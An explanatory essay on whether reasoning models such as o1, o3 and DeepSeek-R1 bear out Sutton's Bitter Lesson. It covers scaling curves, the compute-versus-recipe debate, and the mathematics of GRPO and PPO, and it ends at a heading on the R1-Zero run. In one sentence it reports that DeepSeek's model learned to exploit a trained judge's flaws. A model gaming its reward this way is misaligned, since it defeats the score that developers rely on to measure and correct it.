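# Whether Reasoning Models Support Sutton's Claim That Search and Learning Scale with Computation

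## Sutton's claim and the models said to confirm it

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that in artificial intelligence, general methods that exploit growing computation outperform methods built on researchers' knowledge of a subject, in the long run and by a large margin. He named two methods, search and learning, that seem to keep improving however much computation they receive. Search uses computation to generate, test and compare candidate solutions to a given problem before answering. Learning uses computation to change a system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it does better on later problems.

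In September 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a language model called o1 that wrote out its reasoning at length before it answered. Its accuracy rose with the amount of computation used to train it and the amount used to answer each question. Many people saw these two trends as evidence for Sutton's two methods, learning and search. Others think the improvement came from a new way of training, or from the human writing that such models learn from first.

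### The essay

Sutton's argument starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. A researcher with a project of a few years tends to treat the available computation as fixed, which leaves human knowledge as one of the only ways to improve performance. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it outperform the others. Sutton sees the same pattern in 70 years of research. Researchers build in what they know, which helps at first and gives them satisfaction, but then progress plateaus, and eventually a rival approach succeeds by scaling up search and learning. Sutton concedes that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but argues that in practice they compete for researchers' time, and that hand-built knowledge complicates a system in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

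The essay's example of search is chess, in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A program of this kind plays out possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, scores the positions at the end of each line, and picks the move that leads to the best position it can force. Learning played little part in Deep Blue. Most computer-chess researchers had been working on methods that used human understanding of the game, and Sutton writes that they were dismayed by the result and said "brute force" was not a general strategy.

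Deep Blue relied more on expert chess knowledge than the essay suggests. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, notes in a commentary on the essay that the machine searched some 200 million positions a second at its peak, but scored them with roughly 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge of chess. One feature gave a rook about half the value of an open file when the pawn blocking it could capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's designers thought this rule was critical in the second game of the match. Nielsen therefore considers the machine a hybrid of large-scale search and expert knowledge.

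Go illustrates learning. Researchers spent years trying to avoid search by using human knowledge of the game. Programs succeeded at Go about twenty years after chess, by combining large-scale search with self-play, in which a program plays many games against itself. The result of each game shows which positions led to a win, and the program uses it to improve its value function, an estimate of how good a position is, without any human judgments of positions. As the value function improves, the program plays better, and its games become more instructive. Nielsen notes that DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, with no hand-built features. This fits Sutton's thesis much better than Deep Blue does.

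Nielsen objects to the word "ultimately" because a thesis with no date gives little help to anyone choosing a method for the next five or ten years. Nielsen guesses, without claiming evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the hardware of 1997. Because the claim is about the long run, a single success cannot settle it either way, whether the system is a hybrid or uses a general method. Sutton writes cautiously that search and learning "seem to scale arbitrarily". The essay generalises from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and contains no equation or measured curve to support the claim.

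Sutton also concluded that researchers should build into machines only the methods for finding things out, because they want agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Language models fit this recommendation poorly, since their training begins with an enormous quantity of what humans have discovered and written down.

### How a language model comes to reason

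A language model processes text as tokens, which are short chunks such as common words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It writes by drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the sequence and repeating. The same model can therefore answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next.

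Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each next token in a vast body of text, most of it written by people. The resulting base model continues text fluently and has picked up a great deal of knowledge, but it seldom works through a problem in steps. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a model with a trillion parameters, attributes this to the very low probability that a base model gives to the tokens that begin step-by-step reasoning.

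Those steps matter because a model does only a limited amount of computation for each token. A model asked for 17 × 24 with no working has to produce the answer in very few passes. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, each result becomes part of the input for what follows, and the last step is an easy addition. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought. The journalist Shakeel Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to jotting down working on a scratchpad. A longer chain also means more computation on the question, so its length is a rough measure of how long a model "thinks".

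A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) warns against taking the name to mean that the model reasons as a human does.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The model writes its own attempts at a question, rather than matching a given text as in pretraining. Each attempt receives a number called the reward, and the algorithm changes the model's parameters to make attempts like the well-rewarded ones more likely. A verifier computes the reward. For mathematics, it can be a program that compares the final answer with the known one, and for code, a set of tests that the code must pass. In the simplest version, Raschka explains, a correct answer gets 1, an incorrect one gets 0, and the chain of thought itself gets no reward.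 Some verifiers are themselves trained models that estimate how likely an answer is to be right. They can score answers that no simple check can settle, but they make mistakes of their own.

Three measures recur in the experiments. The first, pass@1, is the chance that one sampled answer is right. The second, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model solves a certain question with probability p on each independent try, then

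pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so a question that the model gets right one time in ten has a pass@10 of about 65%. A high pass@k means that the right answer is somewhere in the pile, and a user without a verifier may still be unable to pick it out. Majority vote, the third measure, is one way of picking: sample many answers and return the most common. It needs no verifier. It works if the right answer turns up more often than any single wrong one. Where one particular mistake is more common than the truth, taking more samples only makes the vote settle on the mistake more reliably.

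### o1 and its successors

In mid-2023, an OpenAI project named RLSlow produced the first results that convinced the team it could scale up the training of reasoning models, according to *An Alien Mind* by Jakub Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist. OpenAI announced its first public reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each and more when it could sample many answers.

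For Sutton's claim two charts in the announcement count for more than the scores. Both plot o1's pass@1 accuracy on AIME problems against compute. In one the compute went into reinforcement learning, in the other into thinking at the time of answering. The compute axis is logarithmic in both, and accuracy climbs more or less steadily along it. Roughly, then,

accuracy ≈ a + b log C

where C is compute, and a and b are constants that differ between the charts. On such a curve every doubling of compute buys the same number of percentage points. Suppose a doubling buys five. The first five points take compute from 1 unit to 2, the next five take it to 4, and a gain of fifty points needs about a thousand times the compute at the start. That is steady improvement, and it is expensive. It cannot go on forever in this form either, because accuracy stops at 100%, so a chart of exam scores could never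 by itself show a method scaling without limit. What OpenAI could show was improvement across the range of compute it had tried.

In its announcement, OpenAI attributed the rising line in the training chart to more reinforcement learning, and it added that the constraints on scaling this approach differ substantially from those on pretraining. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, misread the line as the old pretraining paradigm at work. Researchers already knew that more pretraining made better models, and the new finding was that more reinforcement learning also improved them steadily.

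OpenAI did not publish the method behind o1 and hid the raw chains of thought from users, so outsiders had to guess how the model worked. An essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, set out four hypotheses, ranging from simply training on attempts that a verifier had passed to guiding the model with a tree search like those in game-playing programs. Until the question was settled, outsiders could not tell how much of o1's success came from a general method and how much from particular choices in training.

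DeepSeek, a Chinese company, changed this in January 2025 by publishing a working method and the models trained with it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on a pretrained base model, with rewards on reasoning problems set by fixed rules, chiefly whether the final answer was correct. The company trained one version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, this way without first training it to imitate worked solutions.

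Other developers followed quickly. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, reports in *State of AI* (2025) that o1 was the only reasoning model at the start of 2025. By the end of the year, it found, all AI labs had developed reasoning models, and these ranked highest for intelligence. In July 2026 Raschka called them a standard part of model releases, with settings that let users choose the level of reasoning effort. Hashim attributes most of the past two years' advances in reasoning to chains of thought.

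Nearly all leading models in late 2026 reason in this way, but one of the most prominent, OpenAI's Astra, does not put all of its reasoning into words. It uses a design called recurrent depth, in which part of the network runs repeatedly before the model writes the next token, so some of the reasoning steps never appear in natural language (Kahn, 2026). Pachocki replied to critics that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023, and Hashim infers that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. Unwritten steps are still computation used to answer the question, so they fit Sutton's categories as well as written ones do, but they make the length of a chain of thought a poorer measure of that computation.

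### Two readings

On one reading, these models confirm Sutton's claim. The Alignment Forum essay *o1 a technical primer* presents o1 as completing "a missing piece of the Bitter Lesson" because a decade of ever larger pretraining had used only learning, and o1 added search, which it carries out inside its chain of thought. In the lecture slides *RL for LLMs* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown calls reasoning models a new dimension for scaling and ends with Sutton's sentence about search and learning. Tang and colleagues go further and write that their trillion-parameter experiments validate the lesson and make hand-crafted heuristics redundant. On the rival reading, the gains come from new training recipes, meaning the choices of data, reward, loss function and order of stages that determine how a developer uses compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning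 models* estimates that o1 and its close relatives most likely took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built from, and attributes the jump in performance to an algorithmic innovation equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Epoch AI stresses that the tenfold figure is uncertain, and part of it reflects longer thinking at the time of answering, which is also extra compute. Still, Tang and colleagues' own experience gives the recipe reading some support. When they simply scaled up, they got chains of thought that were hard to read and full of redundancy, and their final pipeline had three stages of reinforcement learning, a change of loss function after the first, and a correction for small numerical mismatches between the software that trains the model and the software that runs it. Both readings can be true of o1, since extra compute did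 not help with this until somebody found a recipe that could use it. They differ on what happens when compute keeps growing and the recipe stays the same. Sutton himself said in September 2025, as the blogger Peike Li reports, that language models are not following the lesson.

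## What would count as support for search and learning

### The argument for confirmation

The argument that reasoning models confirm Sutton's claim needs four premises:

1. Reasoning models improved through learning, in the form of reinforcement learning, and through search, in the form of long chains of thought.
2. The gains keep growing as compute grows.
3. The methods are general and hold little built-in knowledge of mathematics, programming or any other subject.
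4. Rival designs with more human structure did worse.

The first two premises are not enough to support Sutton's claim. He compares search and learning with building in human knowledge, and a system full of hand-written rules can also improve with compute, as Deep Blue did on faster chips. Performance that rises with compute would show only that compute is useful, which few people doubted. The comparison with human knowledge depends on the other two premises.

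As evidence of generality, Shunyu Yao, in *The Second Half*, points to the range of tasks that one recipe now handles: software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics, control of a mouse and keyboard, and long answers to questions. Aidan McLaughlin, in *reasoners problem*, complained that o1 and its contemporaries did badly on the problems people should care about. DeepSeek met a version of this difficulty with tasks such as essay writing, which no fixed rule can score. When the company used a trained model as the judge, its language model learned to exploit the judge's flaws. For such tasks, *DeepSeek-R1* describes using human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. The lack of a reliable score limits where the method works, because extra compute then has no sound target to optimise. It does not make the method less general in Sutton's sense,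 which concerns how much knowledge of a subject people build in.

The most direct evidence that human structure did worse comes from OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, the company gave o1 further training on code and added a hand-designed strategy for choosing what to submit. The resulting system, o1-ioi, worked as follows:

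- It treated each separately scored part of a problem as its own task and wrote 10,000 programs for it.
- It grouped together programs that gave the same outputs on a set of test inputs.
- It ranked the groups using a learned score and several penalties, whose weights the team had tuned on earlier contests.
- It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest parts.

The system scored 213 points out of 600, while choosing at random from the same programs would have averaged 156. OpenAI later ran o3, a successor with considerably more training compute, on the same problems with the same limit of 50 submissions. It scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The only selection rule was to submit the 50 of 1,024 attempts that had used the most thinking. During training, o3 had also learned on its own to check a fast program by writing a slow, simple one and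 comparing their outputs.

This comparison changes both the model and the strategy, so it cannot show how o3 would have done with the hand-designed strategy. When OpenAI held the model fixed, the strategy added 57 points. Sutton would expect both results, since he accepts that human knowledge helps in the short term.

Hand-designed selection also remains in use. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. It did so by clustering programs by behaviour, ranking them and submitting them in rotation, much as o1-ioi had done. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes another gold-medal system, which combines curated problems, synthetic data, reinforcement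 learning and a procedure for refining answers. The paper acknowledges that it remains hard to isolate how much each component contributes in such systems.

Tang and colleagues found that their 104-billion-parameter model needed a hand-designed reward to structure its reasoning and check its own answers, while their trillion-parameter model did both without one. They describe the larger model as free of auxiliary rewards, which is slightly too strong, because it was still rewarded for putting its reasoning and answer inside the required tags. Even so, the result is the kind of evidence the fourth premise needs, because a piece of human design helped at one scale and became unnecessary at a larger one.

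### The rival argument

The rival argument is that the new recipe deserves the credit, because years of growth in compute had little effect on ARC-AGI-1 scores, which jumped when the recipe changed. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a new rule from a few examples. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, which runs the test, pointed out in a statement quoted by Willison (2024) that scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 to only 5% with GPT-4o four years later. Then o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results," concludes ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, which adds that further progress depends on new ideas. Epoch AI's estimate that o1 needed little extra training compute fits this argument.

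Nobody has fully run the experiment that the remark about GPT-4 describes. GPT-4o does very little intermediate work before answering, so the four years of flat scores tested larger pretraining runs but almost no increase in inference-time compute. Part of the jump may also come from data, since OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public training puzzles. Compute still mattered within the new recipe. Increasing it by a factor of 172, or about seven and a half doublings, raised the score by 11.8 percentage points, roughly 1.6 per doubling. The argument does show that developers were not on course to solve these puzzles by scaling up what they were already doing. How much that weakens Sutton's claim depends on the kind of difference a recipe makes.

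### Shift, slope and ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a reinforcement-learning run with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is training compute and R(C) is the share of attempts at held-out problems that the model gets right. R₀ is that share before the run, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

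A better recipe can therefore lower C_mid, raise B or raise A. Lowering C_mid shifts the curve to the left, so that every result takes less compute. Raising B steepens the curve, and raising A lifts its ceiling. The invented example below starts from a recipe with R₀ = 20%, A = 60% and B = 1, and measures compute in units of that recipe's C_mid. Each of the other rows changes one number.

| Recipe | ⅓ unit | 1 unit | 3 units | Ceiling |
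|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Shifted (C_mid = ⅓) | 40% | 50% | 56% | 60% |
| Steeper (B = 2) | 24% | 40% | 56% | 60% |
| Higher ceiling (A = 80%) | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |

At one unit of compute, the shifted recipe and the recipe with the higher ceiling both score 50%, so a developer who tested only at that budget could not tell them apart. One who tested only at a third of a unit would prefer the recipe that ends up 20 points lower. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that a higher score may reflect a higher ceiling, better efficiency or a change in how the researchers measured it. A single jump, such as o3's on ARC-AGI-1, does not show which of these occurred.

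Sutton's claim is compatible with a new recipe that shifts the curve relating performance to compute. If the new recipe needs a tenth of the compute, the old one will get the same result once compute is ten times cheaper. If the price halved every two years, that would take under seven years. Epoch AI estimates a tenfold shift of this kind for reasoning models, though converting a gain into an equivalent amount of compute assumes that the old recipe would eventually have reached the same performance.

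Falling compute prices take longer to offset a steeper curve because the saving grows with scale. In the example, the starting recipe needs 9 units of compute to match the steeper one's result with 3, and 100 units to match its result with 10. In general, it needs the square of the steeper recipe's compute, so if the price falls at a steady rate, the same result takes twice as long to become affordable. The starting recipe does eventually reach that result, but Nielsen's complaint about the word "ultimately" applies fully to someone choosing a method for the next five years.

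Cheap compute cannot remove a difference in ceilings between recipes. The starting recipe will never score 61%, however much compute it gets. If real recipes differ in this way, Sutton's statement that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation" is false as written.

Yet Sutton's main argument is also about ceilings, since it holds that hand-built systems lead at first and then plateau. Khatri and colleagues therefore use the bitter lesson as the heading for their finding that methods that look better at small compute budgets can fall behind at large ones. The finding is weaker support for Sutton than that heading would imply, because they compared only general forms of reinforcement learning, none of which relied on hand-written knowledge of mathematics.

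So a recipe with a lot of built-in knowledge about its subject would count against Sutton if it had a higher ceiling than any general recipe. If one general recipe has a higher ceiling than another, that counts only against the cruder view that compute is enough and the method hardly matters. Even a real ceiling may apply to only one way of using compute, since Khatri and colleagues fit their curves with the model and the training data held fixed. A developer whose gains from reinforcement learning have leveled off can still spend more on a larger base model.

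### General recipes and built-in knowledge

Whether a result supports Sutton's claim depends on whether the recipe is general or contains knowledge of a subject. A practical test is whether an ingredient would carry over unchanged to an unrelated subject. A more stable loss function passes, as does higher numerical precision in a model's last layer, which Khatri and colleagues use to keep each token's probability consistent between the training and sampling software. Neither contains knowledge specific to mathematics. A hand-written list of proof strategies fails because someone would have to write a new list for chemistry. The penalties in o1-ioi also fail because the team fitted them to past programming olympiads.

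Jacob Sussmilch, in *Beyond the Bitter Lesson*, argues that no such line is stable. Telling a model to reason step by step passes on a human discovery about how to think, which is what Sutton warned against, but it is also a general way to spend more compute on a question. Sussmilch adds that "leveraging computation" is vague enough for Sutton's supporters to claim almost any successful method after the fact.

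The objection is a good one, but it considers what kind of thing people build in and overlooks how much. DeepSeek instructed R1-Zero to reason before answering and to put each part in a marked place, but did not limit what the reasoning should contain. The same instruction works for geometry and for law. A second test, which needs no judgment about abstraction, is to remove the ingredient at several levels of compute and see whether the drop in performance shrinks as compute grows. Knowledge of the kind Sutton had in mind should matter less with more compute, and may eventually hurt performance.

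A curriculum, meaning a deliberate choice of which problems the model practises on and when, is partly a general method and partly dependent on human knowledge. Khatri and colleagues permanently drop a problem once the model solves it in at least 90% of attempts. This rule depends only on the model's own success rate, so it would work in any subject. But people wrote the problems, supplied the answers and judged them worth solving. According to Li and colleagues, letting a model set its own problems moves this human contribution to whatever determines which attempts count, such as a program that runs the model's code.

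Human-written example solutions count as human knowledge, since they show a model how people work through particular problems. DeepSeek collected thousands of examples in a conversational style for R1, mainly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read. An intermediate version trained on these examples, but not yet with reinforcement learning, scored 59.0% on the 2024 AIME. R1-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning and no examples, had scored 77.9%. Later stages of training brought the model with examples to 79.8%. Neither comparison with R1-Zero shows whether the examples lowered or raised the best score the model could reach, because the intermediate version had not yet had reinforcement learning and the final one had gone through several more stages of training. The examples' clearest benefit was in following instructions, where the score on one test rose from 46.6% to 71.7%.

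DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, in proportion to the share of words in the intended language. This reward imposes a human preference about how reasoning should look, without adding knowledge of any subject. When DeepSeek tested it on a smaller model, mathematics scores held steady and coding scores fell slightly, so although the reward is part of the training recipe, it can't explain the gains in reasoning. Li and colleagues similarly warn about crediting the algorithm, because two developers can publish the same reinforcement-learning method while using different problems, example solutions and verifiers, any of which may explain the difference in their results.

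### Two recipes and two budgets

A thought experiment can draw a definite prediction from each of the two readings. The old recipe is pretraining followed by imitation of good answers and tuning to human preferences, with short replies. The new recipe adds reinforcement learning on checkable answers, with long chains of thought. The experiment tries each recipe twice, first with the compute that a leading developer could afford for training and answering in 2019, then with the compute it could afford in 2024. The compute reading here is the crude one, that the amount of compute explains nearly everything.

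| | Compute reading predicts | Recipe reading predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe, 2019 compute | Weak reasoning | Weak reasoning |
| Old recipe, 2024 compute | Most of the gain | Little of the gain |
| New recipe, 2019 compute | Little of the gain | Much of the gain |
| New recipe, 2024 compute | The full gain | The full gain |

The first and last rows describe what actually happened, and the readings agree on both, so o1's success does not show which reading is right. The middle rows have only partial evidence. For the old recipe with plenty of compute, DeepSeek's researchers took a majority vote over 64 of GPT-4o's answers to each AIME problem, and accuracy rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. For the new recipe with little compute, they found that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve their early, small base models' results on the same exam. Each result counts against the reading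 that predicted success in that case.

A simplified case shows how the old recipe of next-token prediction alone could fail without having a strict ceiling. *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning* studies the task of determining whether a string of d bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The training texts mix short answers with rare long ones that show intermediate steps. Next-token prediction alone needs extreme amounts of data or computation to learn the task, while adding reinforcement learning lets the model generalise, provided that the long examples are not exponentially rare. If the compute required by the old recipe doubled with every added bit, a thousandfold increase would extend it by only about ten bits. Reinforcement learning would then technically shift the amount of compute required rather than remove a strict ceiling, but with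 limited compute the old recipe would still have a ceiling in practice.

Suppose both middle rows turn out weak. For example, the old recipe might score 0 with 2019 compute and 10 with 2024 compute, while the new recipe scores 5 and 70. If we add compute first and then change the recipe, compute accounts for 10 points of the gain and the recipe for 60. If we change the recipe first, the recipe accounts for 5 points and compute for 65. Historically, compute came first, so the recipe got the credit. The rival argument from timing would therefore look just as convincing even if the two were equally necessary.

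Sutton writes that efforts to build in human knowledge proved a waste once computing power was plentiful and "a means was found to put it to good use". If so, a general method should do poorly with little compute, as Nielsen guesses AlphaZero would have done on the hardware of 1997, and abundant compute should do little until somebody finds a method that can use it. The need for such a method also makes the claim harder to refute, because a supporter can blame any failure of compute on a method that nobody has found yet. A fair test has to fix the method in advance, add compute and see whether the gains continue. If they stop, and resume only when researchers build in more of their knowledge of the subject, that would count against Sutton's claim.

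## How reinforcement learning on checkable answers trains a model to reason

A test of that kind needs a method to hold fixed, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the obvious candidate for reasoning models. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), about a year before R1, as a form of reinforcement learning for mathematics that needs fewer computing resources, and later used it for both R1-Zero and R1. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call it the workhorse of training on verifiable answers. GRPO compares each answer a model writes with the model's other answers to the same question.

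### One training step

For a single question, a training step runs as follows:

1. The model samples a group of answers, 16 in the case of R1-Zero.
2. A rule-based verifier gives each answer its reward, usually 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which expresses how much better or worse the answer did than the rest of its group.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that every token in an answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in an answer with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

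The advantage of answer i, which received reward r_i, is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages in a group always add up to zero (here, 4 × 1.73 ≈ 12 × 0.58). The update therefore favours features that are more common in right answers than in wrong ones, while the effects of features equally common in both roughly cancel out.

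A habit of reasoning can spread this way without anyone describing it. If three of the four right answers check their result before finishing, and three of the twelve wrong ones do too, the advantages of the answers that check add up to 3 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about +3.5, so checking becomes more likely. If only one of the right answers had checked, the sum would have been zero, because checking would have been equally common among right and wrong answers. The same arithmetic will reinforce a useless phrase that happens to be more common in right answers, until other groups of answers cancel the effect.

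The method gives every token in an answer the same advantage, regardless of how much each contributed to the result. If a model writes twenty sound lines and then makes a mistake that leads to a wrong answer, the update makes all twenty lines less likely along with the mistake. Training still works because, over thousands of groups, sound lines appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

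How much a group contributes depends on how evenly it splits. Bay and Yearick prove that, with rewards of 0 and 1, the update equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by a contrast between the right answers and the wrong ones. The proof covers the first update on a fresh group and leaves out the two safeguards described below. For groups of 16 the numbers are:

| Right answers | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Standard deviation |
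|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0 | – | 0 |

A lone success among fifteen failures gets a large advantage, which lets the model learn from a line of reasoning that it seldom produces.

### Clipping and the penalty for drift

Long answers take a lot of compute to generate, so developers often make several updates from one batch. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time, split them into 16 smaller batches, and updated the model on each. After the first update, the model differed slightly from the version that had written the answers, and a large update could push it far in a direction that those answers no longer justified.

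GRPO limits this with a device called clipping. Let ρ be the probability that the current model gives a token, divided by the probability that the model gave it when writing the answer. Training then tries to raise the quantity

J = average of [ min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD ]

where A is the advantage, and the average runs over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers in the group. The clip function replaces ρ with the nearest limit if it falls outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, J stops rising once a token has become 20% more likely, so nothing pushes it further. With a negative advantage, the push stops once the token has become 20% less likely.

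Clipping limits increases in probability much more tightly for rare tokens than for common ones. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.01, which can rise only to 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Training can therefore easily reinforce what the model already tends to do, but has difficulty making unusual choices more likely. In one stage of R1's training, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which lets a token become eleven times as likely. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that lower values cut off the learning signal for many tokens, while higher ones could make training unstable.

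The last term, βD, is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the model in training. If q is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the current model's, then

D = q − log q − 1

This is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. For a token that has become twice as likely, D is about 0.19. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 for R1-Zero, so the penalty on such a token was about 0.0002, while advantages were around 1. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift without limiting how far it could eventually drift.

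Other teams removed the penalty altogether. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the penalty was useful when a trained model supplied the rewards, because such a model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. A program that compares the final answer with the known one stays accurate however the reasoning changes.

### PPO and the value model

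DeepSeek developed GRPO as a simpler version of Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which was already the usual choice for training language models by reinforcement learning. Both algorithms use clipping, but they calculate the advantage differently. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward an unfinished answer will eventually receive. If the prediction falls from 0.6 to 0.1 when the model writes a wrong sum, PPO can penalize the tokens of that sum specifically. GRPO makes no such predictions, so it gives every token in the answer the same advantage.

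PPO's finer judgments require a value model that is usually about as large as the model being trained. They are also hard to get right for long chains of thought. The supplement to the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* notes that a reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier. A false start may still lead to a right answer, so the final reward is hard to predict from an unfinished chain. *VinePPO* (2024) compared value models' predictions with estimates from 256 fresh continuations at each step of a solution. The value models were least accurate at later steps, perhaps because these vary more from one solution to the next and so resemble the training data less.

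Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, watched ordinary PPO fail on long chains of thought. Soon after training began, answers became much shorter and accuracy fell. The team traced this to two faults:

- Developers commonly start the value model as a copy of a reward model, which has learned to score finished answers and gives low scores to incomplete ones. The prediction therefore rises as an answer nears its end, whatever it contains. Early tokens collect the most undeserved credit, which pushes the model towards short answers.
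- PPO uses a setting called λ to control how far the final reward reaches back through the answer. The reward's influence on the value model's training shrinks by a factor of λ with each token. With the usual λ of 0.95, less than 1% of it is left 100 tokens before the end, and practically nothing after 1,000.

Yuan and colleagues first trained the value model on answers from a fixed model, then set its λ to 1 so that the reward no longer decayed. PPO's score on AIME problems rose from 5.6 to 49.0.

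With λ = 1 throughout, PPO becomes much more like GRPO. The intermediate predictions cancel, and a token's advantage is the final reward minus the reward the value model predicted at that point. GRPO instead subtracts the mean reward of the model's 16 attempts at the same question, so it doesn't need to train a value model. In DeepSeek's comparison on a model with 16 billion parameters, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but nearly as well at λ = 1.

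*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2025) then reproduced DeepSeek's approach using PPO with λ = 1 and no drift penalty. Its model, trained from the same 32-billion-parameter base model that DeepSeek had used for a smaller version of R1-Zero, scored 48.1% on the 2024 AIME, against 47.0% for DeepSeek's. The paper emphasises that this took a tenth of the training steps, but each step used 8,192 answers, compared with DeepSeek's 512, so the training probably used more answers in total.

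Reinforcement learning on checkable answers therefore does not depend on GRPO. Hu and colleagues connect their result to the bitter lesson, arguing that the largest gains came from more data, larger models and longer training rather than complex design. But training became slower and unstable when they set λ to 0.95, so their simple method still depended on choosing λ well. The value that worked encodes no knowledge of mathematics, though, and would suit any task with a single reward at the end of a long answer.

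### Groups that give no signal

If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The developer has paid for 16 long answers, and apart from the small drift penalty the model does not change. The same happens when all 16 are right. For a question that the model answers correctly with probability p, and a group of G answers, the chance of this is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

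At low success rates, most groups contain only wrong answers. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time gets at least one right answer in a group of 16 with probability 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%. At a success rate of 15.6%, the average for R1-Zero's base model on the 2024 AIME, the probability is 1 − 0.844^16, or about 93%. DeepSeek used 32 questions per step. If every question had a success rate of 0.1%, an average of about 0.5 groups per step would contain a right answer, and most steps would have none. At 15.6%, about 30 of the 32 groups would contain one.

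More compute can make up for a low success rate, up to a point. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of about 700 answers has an even chance of containing a right one. At one in a million, the group would need about 700,000 answers. If the model never succeeds, a larger group cannot help, so Liu and colleagues treat being able to reach a right answer occasionally as a precondition for this kind of training.

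A model's success rate varies across the problems in real collections. Bay and Yearick examined more than 215,000 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter model had tried 64 times each. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%. Using its success rates, they calculated that 44% of groups of 8 attempts would give no signal, as would 32% of groups of 16. Problems of middling difficulty can improve the model while the hardest ones give no signal, and the improved model may then be able to solve some of the harder ones.

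### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

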